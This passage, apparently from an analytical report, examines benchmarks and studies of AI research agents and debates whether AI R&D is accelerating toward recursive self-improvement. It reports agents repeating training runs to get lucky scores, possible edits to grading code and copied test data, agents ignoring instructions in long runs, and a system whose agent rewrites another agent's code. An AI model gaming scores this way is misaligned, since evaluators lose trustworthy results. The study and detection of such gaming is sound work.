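Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, used the same principle on a smaller scale. (The research environment in *InnovatorBench*, another benchmark, is also called ResearchGym, but the two are unrelated.) They started from 1,387 papers that received special recognition at four major conferences in 2025. A language model extracted basic facts about each, and automatic filters removed papers without public code or data and those that needed a large GPU. The researchers went through the remaining 90 and picked five.

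| Goal of the task | Recognition | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Split text about materials into better tokens | ACL highlight | F1, which combines precision and recall |
| Match images and text when the queries differ from the training data | ICLR spotlight | Recall |
| Explain a model's predictions about a time series | ICML spotlight | Three measures of the explanation |
| Learn new classes without forgetting old ones | ICLR oral | Accuracy |
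| Train a decision-making program on generated experience | ICLR oral | Average reward |

The agent receives the paper's data, evaluation code and older baselines, but not its method. It also receives a description of the goal and a results table with blanks for the agent's method. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings used to test the paper's method. Each task has one primary sub-task. The materials task, for example, has 12 sub-tasks, and the agent has 12 hours and $10 for language model calls. All five tasks run on a single GPU within 24 hours.

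Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back into the code they had prepared and confirmed that it came close to its published results. Otherwise, an agent could fail because of a fault in the code that would have made the original method fail too. People also checked that the code ran and contained no hints of the method.

After each run, another agent checks the logs and file changes for signs of cheating, such as edits to the grading program or copied test data. Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this inspector by planting known tricks. The inspector may be less useful against reruns like those in InnovationEval, because an agent can repeat an experiment many times without altering any file it shouldn't. Agents on ResearchGym can call the grading program as they work, so they too could choose a version that scored well by luck.

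### One success in fifteen runs

An agent with GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the supplied baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its results stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents gave up on experiments too early, managed their time badly, were overconfident in weak ideas and lost track of experiments running in parallel. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 and found a similar gap between what the agents could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

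The one successful run beat both the baselines and the withheld method, which came from an ICML spotlight paper about explaining predictions on time series. The agent could produce work at the level of a recognized paper, by that paper's own measures. If Garikaparthi and colleagues had published only the best run of that task, the agent would have looked as good as the human researchers, while the average over all runs looks close to failure. A laboratory that can make many attempts and tell which one worked would care more about the best run.

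One success in 15 runs is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 30%. They were not quite independent, since there were three runs per task. The models all date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

A sub-task counts as complete if the agent produces a valid result, however poor. The agent failed to complete almost three-quarters of the sub-tasks, so many of its ideas were never fully tested. Its failures are therefore better evidence of weak execution and planning than of a lack of good ideas, much like the failures of the InnovationEval agents that knew about SDPO.

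ResearchGym's normalized score divides the agent's score by the withheld method's score. This is less informative than the share of the human researchers' gain over the baseline that the agent achieved. If the baseline scored 70, the withheld method 80 and the agent 72, the normalized score would be 72/80, or 0.90, although the agent had made only a fifth of the improvement. An agent that submitted the baseline unchanged would get 0.875. The number of runs that beat the baseline, which was one, is easier to interpret.

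### The choice of target

InnovationEval's main result comes from one withheld method and two agents. Scores on MLS-Bench vary a good deal between areas, so an agent that does badly at reinforcement learning might do better at designing attention layers. Epoch plans to repeat the procedure with other discoveries. Even ResearchGym, which has five tasks, recorded a success on only one, so a different choice of papers could easily have made its improvement rate zero.

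As in MLS-Bench, the human methods are ones that succeeded, and neither test had people attempt the same task under the same limits. A competent researcher given 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a better post-training technique might also achieve nothing, so a score of 15% doesn't mean the agent did 15% as well as a typical researcher.

A numerical target has an advantage over expert review, which can favor the reviewers' own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) acknowledges this risk in discussing a study where researchers reviewed agents' papers on questions from the researchers' own work. The score is measured the same way for every approach, but the people who build the test choose the model, the data and the length of training, usually taking them from the human paper. An equally good idea might need different conditions.

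How well SDPO performs depends on the test conditions. Hübotter and colleagues found that its advantage on programming problems grew with model size, probably because larger models make better use of feedback. If Epoch had withheld some other method and tested agents' ideas only on a very small model, an agent that invented SDPO might have received little credit. It would also have received little credit if the test had used Qwen3-8B on biology, where SDPO did worse than GRPO. Testing on several model sizes and kinds of problem would be fairer but would cost more.

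### Keeping the answer secret

A withheld discovery works as a test only until models are trained on it. Epoch's target stayed usable for less than a year, and newer models had probably been trained on it before Epoch published the first results. This makes scores from different generations of models hard to compare, because a higher score could mean that the newer agents are better researchers or only that their models were trained on the paper.

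Publication dates are an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen a method. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 conferences because they probably appeared after the models' training data ended, but researchers often post a paper online months before the conference. A model may also have learned part of an idea from a discussion or a related paper without being able to name the method. GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO" was an obvious sign that it remembered the method, but an agent that remembered only that feedback could serve as a teacher might show no such sign.

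An agent is less likely to have seen research that is still unpublished. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* used questions from two papers that had not yet come out, with the cooperation of the researchers who wrote them. This protects the answers only until the papers are published. After that, the next test needs another unpublished paper and researchers willing to share it.

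## From test results to claims about automated AI research

The study that used the two unpublished papers, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, is one of the most open-ended tests of research agents so far. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent each paper's main research question but no score to improve. The agent had to decide what to try, run the experiments and write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their answer.

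The agents did all the engineering, and the authors rejected both papers. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI already does a large part of their own research work, and outside evaluators think it has noticeably sped up Anthropic's progress. These findings are compatible if AI can speed up research that it can't yet do alone. People disagree about how much AI can speed up research before agents have to come up with new methods themselves.

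### Two questions, six days each

One paper's question was whether developers can describe a language model's personality as a set of separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The other paper was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Its question was how to detect that such a model has become less accurate on new data before anyone knows the correct answers. Both questions called for a new method, and the second required one that used a property specific to these models.

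The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, GPU credits and full web access. It could also send its drafts to AI reviewers. The original authors scored the finished papers on the scales that conference reviewers use.

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
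| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The reviewers objected more to what the agents did after forming their first hypotheses than to a lack of originality. The personality paper scored higher for originality than for anything else, and both reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no method based on the model's inner workings could beat the alternatives. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

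The same agent also wrote an alarm that works with any model and that beat two published methods on artificial data. The alarm's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect alarm) was 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data. A benchmark that tested only the artificial data would have recorded an improvement on the state of the art. The reviewer saw that the method did not answer the question and probably would not be very useful in practice.

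### Failures in judgment and planning

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why the agents failed. In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It had meant to compare three methods, but dropped the other two when the first gave some positive results. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or hand-picked datasets, rejected them on that weak evidence, and each ended up with its least interesting idea.

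The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than reconsidering their approach. They could have started again, since each used less than half of its budget for language model calls. They also ignored instructions as the runs went on, and both papers were longer than the conference allows.

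The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, but the agents solved every other technical problem. Before seeing any results, nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

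Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents they tested dropped attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. The agents in InnovationEval repeated training runs to get better scores by chance. One possible reason is that a shadow evaluation has no numerical score to improve this way.

### How far to trust the rejections

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Some of them were also coauthors of the evaluation. Blind review would remove part of this bias, but it has other flaws. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the one that a conference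 accepts.

Bias might lead reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but it can't explain an excessive page count or a general conclusion drawn from a handful of failed experiments. Outside experts can check the personality paper, but Kirgis and colleagues withheld the agent's TabPFN paper because the original was still unpublished.

The small sample is a more serious limit, with only two questions and one main run on each. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and the agent failed in similar ways, although it did find a real dataset. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. They could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

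As with InnovationEval, no people attempted the task under the same limits, and the original authors had much longer and used far more GPU time. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. That requirement may have contributed to the TabPFN agent's sweeping negative claim.

The leaders of the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they say this could have affected their choices. They worked with people who disagreed with them and recorded predictions in advance. The median predicted chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not expected with certainty.

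### What AI companies measure

AI companies usually report how much work AI does for them or how much faster the work goes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe a test the company repeats with every model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

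This is strong evidence of skill at a fixed engineering problem, and running time is a fair measure of it. Rewriting a program for speed can take ingenuity, but the test doesn't require designing a network that learns better. Favaro and Clark also warn that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a speedup of real training. Even a real training speedup would have a limited effect on a whole project. If running this code took half of a project's time, making the code 52 times faster would make the whole project less than twice as fast.

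Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a much wider range of work. The company introduced it in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

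According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records and found no area of work at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The index also combines very different tasks, so Claude could reach 26% by leading the quarter of the work that is easiest to specify, without designing any new training methods.

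OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Under this definition, people still choose the research priorities.

One of Favaro and Clark's measurements comes closer to testing research judgment. They collected 129 moments in which an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. They gave each model the work up to that point and asked it to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had information about how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better in 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

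The models had an advantage, because Favaro and Clark chose moments when the person was known to have erred. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, since every model faced the same moments, but it doesn't mean Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

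The table includes three further figures from Favaro and Clark, on merged code, coding sessions and a staff poll.

| Measure | Result | What it counts | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's codebase | over 80% by Claude in May 2026 | execution | software that traces the code's origin |
| Speedup of training code | about 3 times to about 52 times | execution and tuning toward a fixed goal | a clock and correctness checks |
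| Success in open-ended coding sessions | 76% in May 2026 | execution | Claude |
| Better next step than the researcher's | 51% to 64% | judgment | Claude |
| Output with AI, compared with none | about 4 times | all research work | 130 employees |
| R&D Automation Index, AL4 | under 1% to 26% | all research work | Anthropic's models |
| Automated research intern | reached in September 2026 | execution | OpenAI |

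None of these measures counts new methods separately. An agent could raise most of them either by inventing an attention mechanism or by fixing a thousand bugs.

The staff poll is probably the weakest evidence. Favaro and Clark themselves think the true gain in March 2026, when they took the poll, was somewhat lower than the median answer of 4 times. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a similar survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

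### An outside estimate of the speedup

METR then investigated the question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion. Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speedup of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

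According to a summary by Globaia, METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

This is better evidence of acceleration than the companies' own figures, because METR measured how fast the models improved instead of how much work AI did. The evidence still depends on what the benchmarks cover. METR's conclusion is about well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not reflect progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, but no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set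 of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single company's progress can also speed up partly because it is catching up with its competitors.

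Mowshowitz is very alarmed despite these qualifications. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic had METR's analysis of the bottlenecks removed from the published report, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for this forecast. Extrapolating the speedup also assumes that AI will go from helping researchers to replacing them, which the speedup doesn't show.

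### Research in which agents beat people

Some studies show agents outperforming researchers at finding methods. Anthropic reported one in April 2026, which Favaro and Clark describe as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The research question was whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. As in MLRC-Bench, the score is the share of a gap that a method recovers. Here the gap runs from the weak supervisor's accuracy up to the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers.

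Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

That is a very large difference, even though the agents had about ten times as many working hours. But the winning result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people chose the problem and the scoring rule. Kirgis and colleagues list the same study among tests with an automatic score, not as open-ended research. Each description fits part of the work, since the agents were free to choose any method but always knew whether a change had helped.

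*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a second case from August 2026, reports that agents' methods for correcting unwanted behavior in AI systems outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers. As the title indicates, people had already described the failures well, so the agents did not have to discover or define the problem. The result is weak evidence of how agents would handle failures that nobody understands yet.

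Both studies are evidence against the idea that agents can only tune what people give them. They also fit the shadow evaluations better than they first seem to, because agents do well when they can test many ideas against a reliable score but badly when they have to decide for themselves what would count as a good result.

### Whether acceleration needs invention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the shadow evaluations, think this second ability is essential. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they accept that agents will speed up progress on narrow goals, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't expect these gains to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. On this view, better arrangements of given layers, like those from AIRA-Compose, provide very little evidence about whether AI could sustain its own development.

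Open-ended research, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, involves more than inventing a new layer. Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognize when to start over. Other obstacles may become apparent only as the field advances, as the need for energy infrastructure for data centers did. Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If most of it aims to improve a known score, their agents' failures matter less.

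Favaro and Clark take nearly the opposite view of what drives progress. They write that ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most work in between consists of making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this work. They therefore expect progress to keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, because each person can direct far more of this work.

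OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives this view some support. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that developers mostly draw on abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of data, rather than designing them from scratch. He tracks progress by the models' prediction error on held-out text. This error, measured as log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. But these figures combine the effects of more compute, more data and better methods, so they don't show how much of the progress would have happened without the better methods.

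The word "incremental" also covers both tuning, such as changing a learning rate, and small inventions, such as SDPO, the withheld method in InnovationEval, which combined known techniques in a new way. An agent with 3,000 GPU-hours achieved only about 15% of SDPO's gain. If ordinary progress depends on a steady supply of such inventions, agents can be excellent at tuning and still leave an important part of the incremental work to people.

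Agents mostly recombine known parts, but so does much human research, so agents could contribute to progress without inventing a completely new mechanism. The speed of research depends more on whether an agent can tell a useful new combination from a useless one without running every experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations were poor at this, while those in the weak-supervision study could rely on the score instead.

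METR's investigation supports Favaro and Clark's more modest claim, since AI seems to have accelerated Anthropic's research before it could do the most important parts of the work alone. METR had earlier criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect faster progress on goals that a computer can check, so the doubling doesn't refute them. They disagree with Favaro and Clark about whether the acceleration will keep leading to further acceleration.

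### When a speedup feeds on itself

Both pairs of writers appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If the fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes its part of research 100 times as fast, and that part used to take half of the time, research as a whole becomes about twice as fast. If that part used to take 95% of the time, research becomes about 17 times as fast. Favaro and Clark put setting direction at a single-digit percentage, which would allow a large speedup. They also report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so the part that people still do may be larger than setting direction.

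For AI progress to sustain itself, each improvement must speed up research by more than the amount of research needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which eight are work that AI can do and two are human judgment. If AI becomes four times as fast, the eight months shrink to two and the project takes four months, so research is 2.5 times as fast. Another fourfold improvement cuts the total to 2.5 months, which makes research 1.6 times as fast again. A third cuts it to about 2.1 months, a speedup of only 1.18 times. If each generation of AI required 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the first two improvements would more than offset this increase, but the third would not.

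The loop in this example slows because the two months of human judgment never shrink. It would continue if AI took over that part as well, or if running many more experiments could replace some of the judgment. The second possibility is limited because agents reduce the human time each experiment takes, but not the compute. Since human judgment is the bottleneck, the next-step test, despite its flaws, is more relevant to the dispute than the 52-fold speedup. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues distinguish between broad and narrow AI capabilities and consider what happens if AI speeds up only narrow ones. They also call for more data on how AI compares with human researchers across the full range of skills, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

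*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment with such a loop running on code. In AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the program of an inner research agent. Each rewritten agent works on a set of machine learning and programming tasks with a fixed budget, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on hidden data. The language models never change, so all the improvement has to come from the scaffold.

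In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, including a new way of choosing which solution to work on and better management of the agent's memory. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of sustained progress. If all 100 agents were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, about four rewrites would still set a new record on average. Two other runs produced two and four accepted rewrites, bringing the average over the three runs to 4.3. Results on four benchmarks not used in the selection are much better evidence. The final agent beat the original on all four, and matched or beat the human-designed agent.

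In the main run, however, the outer agent, which rewrites the research agent, was always Weco's human-designed one, so the system improved its research agent without becoming better at improving it. Srikanth and colleagues later put one of the discovered agents in the outer role. It also found improvements that the system accepted, but the results were too noisy to establish whether it was better at finding them than the human-designed agent, and more runs were too expensive. Unless the outer agent also improves, it has to search with the same ability in every round, while improvements are likely to become harder to find.
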